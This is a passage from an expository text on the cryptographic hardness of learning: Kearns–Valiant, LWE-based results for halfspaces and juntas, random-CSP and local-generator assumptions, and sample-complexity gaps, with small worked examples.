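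A *deterministic finite automaton* reads a string once from left to right, moving between a fixed set of states, and accepts or rejects according to its final state. A program can evaluate one of these formulas with logarithmic memory, so it has only polynomially many memory configurations, and an automaton could have one state for each. But the program has to move back and forth over its input, which an automaton cannot do. Pitt and Warmuth solved this by repeating the input many times in a row. Whenever the program would return to an earlier bit, the automaton reads ahead to that bit in the next copy. An efficient learner for automata would therefore give one for formulas.

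The third class consists of circuits of threshold gates, which can compute the decryption rule with a constant number of layers. Kearns and Valiant regarded these circuits as a simplified form of neural network.

Each of these three hardness results follows from any one of three assumptions, and each assumption has its own learning problem.

| Assumed to be hard | What the input contains | Label |
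|---|---|---|
| Decrypting RSA | powers of x^e mod N, with N and e | last bit of x |
| Recognising squares modulo N | powers of a number z, with N | whether z is a square modulo N |
| Factoring Blum integers | powers of x² mod N, or of its negative, with N | last bit of x |

The last row rests on Michael Rabin's theorem that finding square roots modulo N is as hard as factoring N. For example, an algorithm that finds square roots modulo 77 can be used to factor 77. Suppose we pick 9 at random and give the algorithm its square, 81, which is 4 modulo 77. The square roots of 4 are 2, 9, 68 and 75. The algorithm's input is 4 whichever root we picked, so half the time it returns a root other than ours and its negative. For 9, those other roots are 2 and 75. If it returns 2, then 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77.

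Making examples is harder for the problem in the middle row. Squares are easy to produce, but producing a number that is certainly not a square seems to require the factors of N. Kearns and Valiant pick a random number u that passes an easy preliminary test, which leaves an even chance that u is not a square. If u is not a square, multiplying it by random squares gives random non-squares. Otherwise, the training data is wrong and the model may be useless, so they check each model and repeat with a new u until a model passes.

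Anyone who can factor N can solve all three problems, so the hardness of factoring is the safest of the three assumptions, apart from its restriction to Blum integers.

### Why the form of the model does not matter

Kearns and Valiant call their hardness results *representation-independent* because they apply to every learner whose models make predictions in polynomial time, whatever form those models take. They wanted such results because a hardness proof for one form leaves open whether another form works. This had happened with three-term formulas, which can be learned efficiently if the learner outputs a list of clauses. They argued that the form of a learner's models is secondary as long as the models are accurate and fast. They therefore considered the status of a class unresolved until someone found an efficient learner or proved a representation-independent hardness result.

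For automata, the question was still open. Pitt and Warmuth had shown that if NP is hard for randomised algorithms, no efficient learner can learn n-state automata by outputting automata with at most n^α states, for any fixed α. Their result did not rule out learners that output larger automata, whose size also depended on the required accuracy, or models that were not automata. Kearns and Valiant ruled out both, but they had to assume more than Pitt and Warmuth did.

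The theorem also limits how far an efficient algorithm can compress labelled data. Suppose the shortest formula that fits a sample of S bits has length s. An efficient algorithm that always found a fitting model of at most s^α · S^β bits, with β below 1, would also be an efficient learner, by the Occam's razor theorem, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in 1987. So under any of the three assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for any α and any β below 1. With β = 0.99, this rules out finding even models that are only a little shorter than the sample, when the sample is large enough. Kearns and Valiant concluded that finding weights for a threshold circuit that fit the data remains intractable even if the network may be much larger than necessary.

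### Learners that ask questions

Dana Angluin had found an efficient algorithm that learns finite automata if it can ask for the labels of strings it chooses. If one of the three assumptions holds, no efficient algorithm can learn automata from random examples alone, so asking for labels makes efficient learners more powerful. The same is true of formulas in which each variable appears once.

Angluin and Kharitonov showed the limits of this advantage in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* A learner that asks for the label of an input is asking for the decryption of a ciphertext of its choice, which cryptographers call a *chosen-ciphertext attack*. This attack breaks simple systems. If Alice encrypts by squaring modulo 77, for example, an attacker can square 9 to get 4 and ask her to decrypt it. If she answers 2, the attacker learns that 9 − 2 = 7 is a factor of 77.

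Angluin and Kharitonov therefore used encryption systems that remain secure under such an attack. Moni Naor and Moti Yung had built one, and later improvements allowed such systems to be built under any of the three assumptions. The proof turns a learner into an attacker. The attacker encrypts random bits to make the learner's random examples, passes the learner's questions to the decryption service, and finally gives the learner the intercepted message to predict. If the learner predicts well, the attacker breaks the system.

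Tricks such as repeating the input work only on inputs of the right form. Random examples always have that form, but a learner that can choose inputs and request their labels may choose a string whose copies disagree. The attacker must label that string correctly without knowing the rule, which is easy if the rule rejects all such strings. The class must then contain rules that check the form of their input as well as decrypting it.

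A single automaton of polynomial size cannot check that a string consists of many copies of the same word. Several automata can do this together if each checks part of the string and the rule accepts only when all of them accept. Intersections of automata are therefore hard to learn even with questions, although single automata are not. A formula can check that six copies of a variable agree by requiring that the first implies the second, the second implies the third, and so on until the sixth implies the first. Each copy appears twice in the check and once in the original formula, so formulas in which each variable appears at most three times are hard to learn even with questions. Formulas in which each variable appears only once are learnable. The same proof covers constant-depth threshold circuits and context-free grammars.

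For DNF formulas and for ANDs of clauses, Angluin and Kharitonov proved that if an efficient learner that asks questions can learn the formulas, one that asks none can learn them too, as long as the formulas and the distribution of inputs have descriptions of polynomial size. The proof assumes one-way functions that even polynomial-size circuits cannot invert. It attaches to every input x a digital signature and a step-by-step record of the signature's verification. A somewhat longer formula can check the record and accept only if the signature is valid and x satisfies the original formula. The learner cannot sign new inputs, so the answer to any question about an x it has not already seen is 0. The result does not contradict the algorithm that learns DNF formulas using questions when the inputs are uniformly random, since a random string almost never contains a valid signature.

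### The state of the factoring assumption

The best published factoring method for large RSA numbers is the number field sieve, whose running time is roughly

exp(1.92 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is not polynomial in the number of digits. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), which tracks claims that RSA has been broken, listed no published method much faster than this as of 29 November 2026.

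Factoring records have nevertheless advanced. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had factored a challenge number of 260 digits, or 862 bits. Later that month, an Anthropic engineer factored a 270-digit number with the help of Claude, the company's AI model. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), this took coordinated computing capacity but no new algorithm. Each record is for a number of one size, whereas the assumption is about how the work grows with size. By the formula above, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes about a hundred billion times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one. A learner with enough machines can now learn the decryption rule for an 862-bit key by first factoring N, but a longer key makes this infeasible again.

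Shor's algorithm factors integers in polynomial time on a quantum computer, although nobody has yet built one large enough to run it on real keys. A quantum learner could read N from its first example, factor it and compute d, so the theorem limits only classical learners. To prove hardness for quantum learners, theorists use lattice problems, though *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a new quantum algorithm that weakens the structured versions of these problems.

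The published record may also be incomplete. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that a new discovery affecting algorithms in current use was valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that the agency's chief technology officer would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involves quantum computers.

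If these weaknesses turn out to include a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers, all three assumptions fail. Kearns and Valiant's reductions would still be correct, but they would no longer be evidence that anything is hard to learn. They would not provide a learner for formulas or threshold circuits either, so these classes could still be hard to learn, but the case for that would have to rest on other assumptions, such as learning with errors.

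## How simple a hard class can be: halfspaces, small formulas and shallow networks

RSA decryption still takes circuits of logarithmic depth or several layers of threshold gates, and many rules that people try to learn are simpler than that. One of the simplest is the *halfspace*, which gives every input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold:

f(x) = 1 if a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_N·x_N > θ, and f(x) = 0 otherwise.

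An efficient learner can learn a single halfspace by linear programming, whatever the distribution of inputs. An *intersection* of k halfspaces outputs 1 only if all k of them do, as when a bank lends only to applicants who meet the cutoff on each of k scores. Nobody knows an efficient learner even for k = 2, and there is hardly any evidence that none exists (Tiegel 2026, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*). Learning an intersection of two halfspaces is known to be NP-hard if the learner must output an intersection of a constant number of halfspaces. For improper learners, which can output any kind of hypothesis, theorists have proved hardness for many halfspaces and then tried to reduce the number.

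Kearns and Valiant's method needs a cryptosystem whose decryption rule belongs to the class being proved hard to learn. In *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, Klivans and Sherstov use lattice-based cryptosystems designed by Oded Regev that meet this requirement.

### Linear equations with small errors

One of Regev's systems is based on *learning with errors* (LWE). The secret s is a list of n numbers modulo p. Each sample consists of a random list a and the number b = ⟨a, s⟩ + e modulo p, where e is a small random error. The task is to find s or, in the decision version, to tell such samples from completely random ones. Here are four samples with n = 2, p = 23 and s = (4, 7).

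| a | ⟨a, s⟩ mod 23 | Error e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| (9, 1) | 20 | −1 | 19 |
| (3, 8) | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| (11, 6) | 17 | 1 | 18 |

Without the errors, the first two rows would determine s. With them, solving 5s₁ + 2s₂ = 12 and 9s₁ + s₂ = 19 gives s = (2, 1) instead of (4, 7), and predicts 14 for the third row instead of 22. Elimination multiplies equations by large numbers, which multiplies their errors too. Trying all 529 secrets is feasible in the toy case, but not with n = 512 and a 19-bit p, where the secret has 9,728 bits.

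In the cryptosystem, Alice publishes the samples and keeps s secret. To send her a bit, Bob adds up a random subset of the rows and, if the bit is 1, adds 11 (half of 23, rounded down) to the last number. If he picks the first, third and fourth rows, their sum is (19, 16) with last number 52, which is 6 modulo 23. To send a 1, he adds 11 to the 6 and sends (19, 16) and 17. Alice computes 17 − (4 · 19 + 7 · 16) = −171, which is 13 modulo 23. This is 11 plus the total error, 2. On a circle of 23 numbers, 13 is closer to 11 than to 0, so she reads a 1.

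Regev proved that anyone who can break this system efficiently can also use a quantum computer to approximate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in *every* n-dimensional lattice to within a factor of about n^1.5. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n given vectors. Breaking typical keys is therefore at least as hard as approximating this length in the worst lattices. There is no such guarantee for common number-theoretic problems such as factoring.

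### From the ciphertext to halfspaces

The rule to learn is Alice's, which turns the bits of a ciphertext into a message. Klivans and Sherstov rewrite it in four steps.

1. Write the ciphertext in binary, with five bits per number and 15 bits in all. Each bit of the first two numbers then contributes a fixed amount to ⟨a, s⟩. For the first number, the bits worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 contribute 4, 8, 16, 9 and 18, which are 4 times their values modulo 23. For the second number the amounts are 7, 14, 5, 10 and 20.
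2. Let S be the last number minus the contributions of all the 1-bits, without reducing the total modulo 23. Bob's ciphertext gives S = 17 − (4 + 8 + 18) − 20 = −33. S always lies between −111 and 22.
3. Alice reads a 0 exactly when S is within 5 of a multiple of 23. Seven multiples matter in this range, from −115 to 23. She therefore reads a 1 exactly when (S − c)² > 30 for each of these seven values c. For S = −33, the smallest of the seven squares is 100.
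4. Multiply out the squares. Each inequality becomes a weighted sum of the 15 bits and their 105 pairwise products. If the learner receives the products as additional inputs, each inequality is a halfspace over 120 inputs, and the rule is an intersection of seven halfspaces.

Anyone can compute the products from the ciphertext, so supplying them does not make the rule easier to learn, just as supplying the squares did not help with RSA. An efficient learner for intersections of halfspaces would therefore let an eavesdropper read Bob's messages.

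For general n, the rule needs about n·log₂ p halfspaces. With n = 512, that is about 9,700 halfspaces over 47 million inputs. Adding inputs that are always 0 increases the number of inputs, N, without changing the rule. Therefore, if LWE is hard, no efficient learner can learn intersections of N^ε halfspaces over N inputs, for any fixed ε > 0. This holds even if the weights are small and the learner only has to beat guessing by a noticeable margin.

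The halfspaces need the products as inputs. Klivans and Sherstov show that the decryption rule includes parity as a special case, and no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces computes parity. The halfspaces can decrypt only because the inputs are far from uniformly random, since the bits determine the products. The method did not extend to DNF formulas because small DNF formulas cannot compute parity either.

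An intersection of halfspaces is also a small neural network, with one hidden layer of threshold gates and an output gate that is on only when all of them are on. Kearns and Valiant's hardness result needed an unspecified constant number of layers, and Klivans and Sherstov reduced this to one hidden layer.

Fewer halfspaces are enough for hardness under the stronger assumption that no quantum algorithm can solve the relevant lattice problems in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. According to Tiegel, the method of Klivans and Sherstov then shows hardness for any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log N, and Tiegel's own proof shows it for any number that grows faster than log log N. The hard examples look like Gaussian noise in every direction except a secret one, along which the points lie in thin parallel slabs. The slabs alternate between label 1 and label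 0, so a point has label 1 if it lies outside all the 0-slabs, and squaring again turns this condition into halfspaces. For k halfspaces, the proof rules out learning in time N^o(k/(log k + log log N)). The bound cannot be much stronger on such data, because an algorithm that fits polynomials of degree proportional to k learns these examples in time N^O(k).

### Constraint puzzles as learning problems

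Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, proposed a way to prove hardness that does not rely on decryption. It uses the fact that an efficient learner is very unlikely to fit a large sample with random labels. If the learner's random choices and the examples it draws take q bits to write down, it can output at most 2^q models. If m labels are fair coin tosses, any fixed model errs on a quarter of them or fewer with probability at most 2^(−m/8). The chance that at least one of the possible models does this well is therefore at most 2^(q − m/8), which is tiny once m is well above 8q. So if a learner does fit a large sample, the labels are almost certainly not random. It follows that if no efficient algorithm can tell samples that fit a rule in the class from samples with random labels, the class has no efficient learner.

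This requirement is weaker than the one in cryptography, where a cipher has to resist every attacker. Here, one can fix the learner first and then choose a sample too large for it.

Daniely and colleagues looked for such samples in *constraint satisfaction problems*. In random K-SAT, a formula consists of m clauses, each an OR of K randomly chosen literals over n variables. If m is a large enough multiple of n, almost surely no assignment satisfies every clause, but *refuting* a given formula, which means proving that no assignment satisfies it, seems to be hard. Refuting is connected to learning if we treat each clause as an input and each assignment as a rule that labels a clause by whether the assignment satisfies it. A satisfying assignment is then a rule that fits the data.

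Refuting becomes easier as the number of constraints m grows, so the proofs need constraints that stay hard to refute even when there are n^d of them, for every d. The 2014 version of the paper assumed this for a broad family of constraints, measuring a constraint's difficulty by how many inputs one has to fix to make it false. This assumption implies that DNF formulas and intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn whenever the number of terms or halfspaces grows without bound.

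### How the assumption fell

About a year later, Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer (2015) showed in *How to refute a random CSP* that the assumption was false. The difficulty of refuting random constraints depends on how random their satisfying patterns can look. For example, suppose each constraint holds when exactly two of its four literals are true. In a satisfying pattern such as 1100, only two of the six pairs of positions agree, while in a random pattern three agree on average. Given slightly more than n random constraints, an efficient algorithm can certify that under every assignment about half the pairs agree across all the constraints, so no assignment can satisfy them all.

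Their general theorem covers constraints for which no distribution over satisfying patterns looks uniform on every set of t positions. An efficient algorithm refutes random instances of such constraints once they contain about n^(t/2) constraints, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem applies with t = 4 to the constraints behind the DNF result and to the majority of 25 or more literals, which Daniely and colleagues had used in their result on learning halfspaces from noisy labels. About n² constraints are therefore enough for refutation in both cases, however long each constraint is, whereas the assumption had required the number to grow with constraint length.

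*Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), a later paper in the same line of work, acknowledges that the assumption was speculative and concerned problems that hardly anyone had studied. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had already replaced it in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (2014) with an assumption about K-SAT alone: for some function f that grows without bound, refuting random K-SAT formulas with n^f(K) clauses is hard.

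The attack does not break this assumption. An OR of K literals accepts every pattern with an odd number of true literals, and these patterns look uniform on any K − 1 positions. The algorithm therefore needs about n^(K/2) clauses, which grows with K. Allen and colleagues themselves call the assumption quite plausible. If it holds, no efficient learner can learn DNF formulas, or intersections of halfspaces, when the number of terms or halfspaces grows faster than log n.

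### Generators that read a few bits

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, brought the number of terms back to any quantity that grows without bound. They use Oded Goldreich's generator, in which each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, where k is a constant. A public random list gives the k positions for each output bit, and a fixed function P computes the bit from the seed bits at those positions.

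Suppose the seed is 0110, k = 3, and P(a, b, c) = a + bc mod 2. The list (2, 4, 3) picks the bits 1, 0 and 1, so the output bit is 1. In the learning problem, the input is the list and the label is the output bit. Each position on the list becomes four bits with a single 1, so (2, 4, 3) becomes 0100 0001 0010.

The rule is then a short DNF formula. P outputs 1 on four patterns, 100, 101, 110 and 011, and the formula has one term for each. The term for 101 is true when the first position on the list is not one where the seed has a 0, the second is not one where it has a 1, and the third is not one where it has a 0. This is an AND of six negated variables. In general, the formula has at most 2^k terms, and the seed determines which variables appear in them.

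As with the pseudorandom inner product, a learner for such formulas would break the generator, here by training on some of the output bits and predicting the rest. The test needs more output bits than the learner uses, say n^s, and a larger s requires a larger k. To rule out every polynomial-time learner, the number of terms must therefore grow without bound, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The result cannot be extended to a fixed number of terms, because Valiant's clause method is efficient in that case.

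The constants are large, however. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett suggested a function *P* that adds *a* bits modulo 2 and then adds the majority of *b* others. They conjectured that it is secure for *a* ≥ 5*s* and *b* > 36*s*. For *s* = 2, *k* is at least 83, and the formula above has about 2^82 terms.

Assuming a slightly weaker version of that conjecture, Daniely and Vardi also showed that learning an intersection of k halfspaces, for constant k, takes time at least of order n^(βk) for some constant β. The full conjecture allows β = 1/11. Even then, the bound is trivial for two halfspaces, because reading one input takes longer than n^(2/11).

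### Juntas and decision trees

A *κ-junta* is a rule that depends on only κ of its N input bits, and the learner does not know which. If N is a million and κ is 10, an unbounded learner can write its model in 1,224 bits, with 20 bits for each relevant position and 1,024 for the table of labels. The obvious algorithm has to search about 3 × 10^53 sets of ten positions, and in general it takes time N^O(κ). A *decision tree* tests one bit at a time until it reaches a labeled leaf, and every κ-junta is a decision tree with at most 2^κ leaves. The best known algorithm for trees with N leaves takes time N^O(log N).

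Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proved in 2010 that juntas with κ of order log N are hard to learn, but their proof relied on a combination of two new assumptions. Servedio still listed efficient learning of juntas and decision trees as an open question in 2025. Vardi derived the hardness of learning both from LWE in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (November 2026). The paper credits AI tools, mainly GPT-6 Astra, with help in developing the results.

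The proof starts from Regev's cryptosystem, as Klivans and Sherstov's did, but expands the input so that decryption depends on very few of its bits. Bob's ciphertext was (19, 16) and 17. The expansion replaces 19 with a table of its multiples 0 · 19, 1 · 19, …, 22 · 19 modulo 23, and 16 with a table of its own multiples. Alice now reads entry 4 of the first table, which is 7, and entry 7 of the second, which is 20. Their sum is 27, or 4 modulo 23, and 17 − 4 = 13 as before. Her secret determines which entries she reads, so they are the same for every ciphertext, and anyone can compute the tables without the secret.

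A single table for both numbers would list ⟨a, s⟩ for each of the 529 possible s, and the rule would read only one entry. Longer blocks reduce the number of entries the rule reads but make the tables much longer. In general, the rule reads one entry for each of J blocks, plus the last number. Since decryption tolerates small errors, the rule needs only about log₂(64J) bits of each entry. It is therefore a junta on about J·log₂ J bits, where J is proportional to n·log n/log N. Any rule on κ bits is a DNF formula with at most 2^κ terms, so the parity inside the decryption rule no longer matters when κ is small.

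To bring κ down to log N, the tables must be so long that log N is about √n · log n. A learner that runs in time polynomial in N then takes more than polynomial time in n, so the usual assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm solves LWE does not rule it out. Vardi therefore assumes that LWE is also hard for much slower algorithms, either those running in time 2^O(n^β) for a single fixed β between 1/2 and 1 or, in a stronger version, those running in time 2^o(n). Both versions assume that no such classical algorithm can tell LWE samples from random ones with an advantage above 1/10.

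| LWE resists attacks that take time | No polynomial-time learner for κ-juntas, or trees with 2^κ leaves, once κ is |
|---|---|
| 2^O(n^β) | of order (log N)^(1/β − 1) · (log log N)² |
| 2^o(n) | growing faster than log log N · log log log N |

For β = 2/3, the first threshold is √(log N) · (log log N)². Both thresholds are below log N for large N, so the hard trees have fewer leaves than any fixed power of N. Under the stronger version, no algorithm can learn (log N)-juntas, or trees with N leaves, in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²). Known algorithms take time N^O(log N), so the exponents differ only by a factor of (log log N)². The results cover improper learners, but the inputs follow the distribution that the tables produce.

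With so many training examples, even rare decryption errors could spoil the argument. Vardi chooses the parameters so that, for all but a tiny fraction of keys, every possible ciphertext decrypts correctly. In Regev's system, if the published samples are truly random instead of LWE samples, a ciphertext contains almost no information about the message, even for an attacker with unlimited computing time. The learner's model then predicts a new message with probability very close to 1/2. On LWE samples it succeeds with probability about 81%, so it tells the two cases apart, which completes the proof.

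The theorem also covers DNF formulas with at most 2^κ terms of at most κ literals each. Daniely, Shalev-Shwartz and Vardi use formulas with fewer terms, but long ones. Of the earlier hardness results for DNF, only the one from 2010 applied to short terms. Vardi's result is also the first, to the author's knowledge, to derive the hardness of polynomial-size DNF formulas from LWE.

| Hard to learn | Assumption | Proved by |
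|---|---|---|
| N^ε halfspaces | polynomial-time hardness of LWE | Klivans and Sherstov |
| halfspaces, more than order log log N | lattice problems need time 2^Ω(n), even on quantum computers | Tiegel |
| DNF terms or halfspaces, more than order log N | random K-SAT | Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz |
| DNF terms or halfspaces, any growing number | local generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| juntas, decision trees and DNF with short terms | subexponential hardness of LWE | Vardi |

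Vardi leaves open whether juntas on order log log N bits are hard, and whether any of this holds for uniformly random inputs.

### Networks with one or two hidden layers

Modern networks mostly use ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Four such neurons can compute the local-generator rule, one for each term. For the term with six negated variables, the neuron computes 1 minus the sum of the variables, so it outputs 1 if all six are 0, and 0 otherwise. At most one of the four terms can hold for a given list, so the sum of the four neurons is the label. Thus no efficient learner can learn networks with one hidden layer if the number of neurons may grow without bound, however slowly. Under the assumption about the specific function P, the running time for a constant number k of neurons is again at least of order n^(βk).

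These inputs have a very special form. Daniely and Vardi therefore also proved hardness for more natural distributions.

| Hidden layers | Distribution of inputs |
|---|---|
| one | independent bits, with a suitable bias away from 1/2 |
| two | uniformly random bits |
| two | independent standard Gaussian numbers |

In each case, a polynomial-time learner would break local generators, even if it could output any kind of model. The table does not include networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs. Earlier hardness results for shallow networks on natural distributions mostly covered only gradient descent and algorithms that use averages over the data. They did not cover stochastic gradient descent, which uses individual examples.

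The weights in these constructions encode a secret seed, whereas the weights of a natural target network would not. Daniely and Vardi had partly addressed this difference in 2020 by showing that, if random K-SAT is hard to refute, learning networks with one hidden layer remains hard even when the target's weights come from certain natural random distributions.

In 1989 Leonard Pitt asked whether an efficient learner can learn finite automata from uniformly random strings. The same technique shows that, if local generators exist, no efficient learner can do even slightly better than guessing on this problem.

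### The assumptions as of December 2026

LWE is the best supported of the assumptions behind these results, because Regev linked it to worst-case lattice problems. Tiegel notes that all known algorithms for these lattice problems, including quantum ones, take time 2^Ω(n), and that a faster one would be a major breakthrough. Vardi's subexponential assumptions are stronger than the polynomial-time hardness that Klivans and Sherstov assumed, but they follow from Tiegel's assumption.

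The quantum algorithm that Aaronson reported in November 2026 weakens structured lattice problems. In the structured versions of LWE, a few random numbers generate a block of equations, which makes cryptographic keys shorter and gives the lattice extra symmetry. The proofs of Klivans and Sherstov and of Vardi use plain LWE, in which every coefficient is independently random, and Tiegel assumes hardness for general lattices. The reported algorithm therefore does not affect these results. Solving structured instances does not by itself solve plain LWE, although the converse holds.

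If a later quantum algorithm solved plain LWE, it would weaken the theorems to different degrees. Vardi's assumptions concern classical attackers, so they could still be true, but the hardness of lattice problems would no longer support them, because Regev's argument turns an attack on LWE into a quantum algorithm for those problems. Tiegel's assumption is that lattice problems have no fast quantum algorithm, so it would fail if the new algorithm led to one.

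The K-SAT assumption has withstood decades of work on refutation. Allen and colleagues describe a powerful family of sum-of-squares algorithms that provably needs more than polynomial time when there are noticeably fewer than n^(K/2) clauses. Local generators are newer, and Tiegel counts them among the less standard assumptions. Applebaum and Lovett showed that functions such as the one they proposed resist two classes of attack, which included every attack known as of 2021. Daniely and Vardi also assume less about the generator than cryptographers usually do, since they allow an attacker an advantage of up to 1/3. Their assumption covers only polynomial-time attackers, though, so it does not rule out learners for these classes that take only slightly more than polynomial time.

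## Classes that can be learned quickly only with extra examples

Efficient learners cannot learn pseudorandom functions or RSA decryption from any polynomial number of examples. Proving this takes only a lower bound, which shows that every efficient learner fails. To prove a sample gap, one must show that efficient learners fail on small samples and also give a fast algorithm that succeeds on larger ones.

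Blumer and colleagues suggested at the end of their 1989 paper that there might be general trade-offs between the number of examples and the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. Several known algorithms are consistent with this. The clause method for three-term formulas uses many more examples than an unbounded learner needs, and Angluin's algorithm for finite automata makes many queries in addition to using an ordinary sample. But better algorithms might not need the extra data. Decatur and colleagues built the first classes for which efficient learners provably need extra examples, assuming that one-way functions exist.

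### One bit of a hidden string per example

The simplest of these classes uses a pseudorandom generator G that stretches an n-bit seed s into p(n) bits, where p can be any polynomial with p(n) ≥ n. The inputs are split into p(n) groups of about equal size, for instance by alphabetical order. The rule for seed s labels every input in group i with the i-th bit of G(s). Each example reveals one bit of G(s), and a second example from the same group reveals nothing new.

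With the six-bit toy generator from the inner-product task, an unbounded learner can again identify the seed from one group 1 example and one group 2 example. A learner that can't search the seeds gets two of the six bits from the same examples.

At a realistic size of n = 128 and p(n) = 16,384, the class has 2^128 rules. By the finite-class bound, about 9,300 examples are enough for an unbounded learner to reach 1% error with a 1% risk of failure. An efficient learner can fill in a table of 16,384 bits. There are 2^16,384 possible tables, so the same bound gives about 1.14 million examples.

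Decatur and colleagues show that an efficient learner needs many examples by choosing an unfavourable distribution. An input comes from one fixed group with probability 1 − 4ε, and otherwise from a random one of the other groups. At ε = 0.01, only 4% of the examples, or about 6,550 out of 163,840, can reveal anything about the other groups, so the learner sees fewer than half of the 16,384 bits. It cannot predict the unseen bits better than by guessing, because doing so would distinguish G(s) from a random string. The unseen groups make up more than 2% of the distribution, and the learner errs on about half of them, so its error exceeds 1%.

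In general, the unbounded learner needs at most on the order of n/ε examples, while the efficient learner needs on the order of p(n)/ε, and that many are enough. The gap is a factor of at least p(n)/n, which can be any fixed power of n. On uniformly random inputs, where each group appears equally often, the efficient learner needs fewer examples, on the order of the smaller of p(n)·log(1/ε) and p(n)·log p(n).

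### A seed that enough data reveals

Decatur and colleagues also proved that, if one-way functions exist, the gap can be chosen almost freely for uniformly random inputs. Let k = n^d/ε with d ≥ 2, and let g be nearly any factor that grows at most polynomially in n. Then there is a class for which the unbounded learner needs on the order of k examples and the efficient learner needs on the order of g·k. For a fixed error of 10%, each rule in this class has three parts.

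- On half of the inputs, the label is the output of a pseudorandom function with an n-bit key s.
- On a quarter of the inputs, almost every label is 0, but a small fraction of the labels are bits of an encoded copy of s.
- On the remaining quarter, the labels repeat the k bits of a random string u.

An unbounded learner finds s by trying all the keys against the examples from the first part. It still needs on the order of k examples because of u, which is included only to fix this number exactly. An efficient learner gets nothing useful from the first part but must predict most of its labels to reach 10% error, so it has to read s from the second part. The encoded copy has m bits, and a random example reveals one of them with probability only about m/(4gk), so the learner needs on the order of g·k examples.

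This would not work with an ordinary code, because a few bits of the copy could reveal something about the key. Decatur and colleagues mix random numbers into the message before encoding it. For example, one can hide the number 3 modulo 11 by picking a random r, say 5, and publishing values of 3x + r. The value at x = 1 is 8, which is compatible with every possible secret a, since r could be 8 − a. The value at x = 2 is 0, and subtracting 8 from it gives the secret, −8 = 3 modulo 11. Their full scheme uses longer polynomials and a second code on top. A small constant fraction of the encoded bits reveals nothing about the key s, while a larger constant fraction determines it, even if some of the bits are wrong. The efficient learner therefore goes from no information about the key to all of it when its sample grows by a constant factor.

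Wrong labels can create a gap between efficient and unbounded learners. In another of their classes, both learners need on the order of k examples when all labels are correct. If each label is wrong with probability 1/4, the unbounded learner still needs on the order of k, but the efficient one needs on the order of k²/n². For k = n³/ε, that is n⁴/ε² examples against n³/ε. Each encoded bit in this class occupies a field, and a pseudorandom function chooses the small fraction of positions in it that carry information. Suppose the fraction is 1%. With correct labels, a field that encodes a 0 has only 0s and one that encodes a 1 has 1% ones, so a few hundred labels are usually enough to tell them apart. With noise, the efficient learner has to distinguish 25% ones from 25.5%, which takes tens of thousands of labels.

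### Decision lists

The rules in these classes are circuits of polynomial size. Servedio (1998), in *Computational sample complexity and attribute-efficient learning*, found larger gaps for much simpler rules called decision lists. A *decision list* is a series of tests, each with an answer, and an input's label is the answer for the first test it passes. In a *k-decision list*, each test is an AND of at most k literals. Ronald Rivest had found a polynomial-time learner for k-decision lists that, for any constant k, needs on the order of n^k/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor.

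Servedio's rules use a *one-way permutation* f, a one-way function that permutes the strings of each length, so every output has exactly one preimage. A standard candidate is raising a fixed number to the power v modulo a large prime. The rules also use a *hard-core bit* B(v), which is easy to compute from v but which no efficient algorithm can predict from f(v) better than guessing.

As a toy example, let f(v) = 2^v modulo 13, which permutes the numbers from 1 to 12, and let B(v) be 1 if v is above 6. Starting from the secret 3 and applying f four times gives

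3, 8, 9, 5, 6.

The bits of the first four numbers form the hidden string, 0110. An input consists of a number and a position. If the number is 6, the end of the chain, the label is the bit of the hidden string at that position. Otherwise the label is 0.

Suppose an unbounded learner sees the number 6 with position 2 and label 1. It finds the exponent that gives 6, which is 5, then the exponent that gives 5, which is 9, and so on back to 3. It has then learned the whole rule from a single positive example. With a large prime, each backward step requires computing a discrete logarithm, which appears to be hard, so an efficient learner has to collect the hidden bits one at a time.

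In the real construction, the first m input bits must match the end of the chain, and the other m bits select a position. The sets of k bits among these other m have a fixed order, and the first set whose bits are all 1 gives the position. The rule is therefore a k-decision list. Its first m tests reject any input whose first m bits don't match, and each later test checks whether k particular bits are all 1 and, if so, outputs one hidden bit.

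For m = 128 and k = 2, the inputs have 256 bits and the hidden string has 8,128. At 1% error and 1% risk of failure, an unbounded learner needs 459 examples. If positive inputs have a probability of at least 1%, the sample almost certainly contains one. If they are rarer, always answering 0 is accurate enough. When 6% of the inputs have the right beginning and are spread evenly over the hidden bits, an efficient learner's error is still above 1% after 33,800 examples, because they reveal only about a quarter of the string.

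If one-way permutations exist, the unbounded learner needs on the order of 1/ε examples and the efficient learner needs on the order of n^k/ε. For Decatur and colleagues' first class, the unbounded learner's bound was n/ε. Because of Rivest's algorithm, no class of k-decision lists can force an efficient learner to use many more examples than Servedio's class does. The gap exists for this special class but not for the class of all k-decision lists, where even an unbounded learner needs on the order of n^k/ε examples.

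### Learning when few attributes matter

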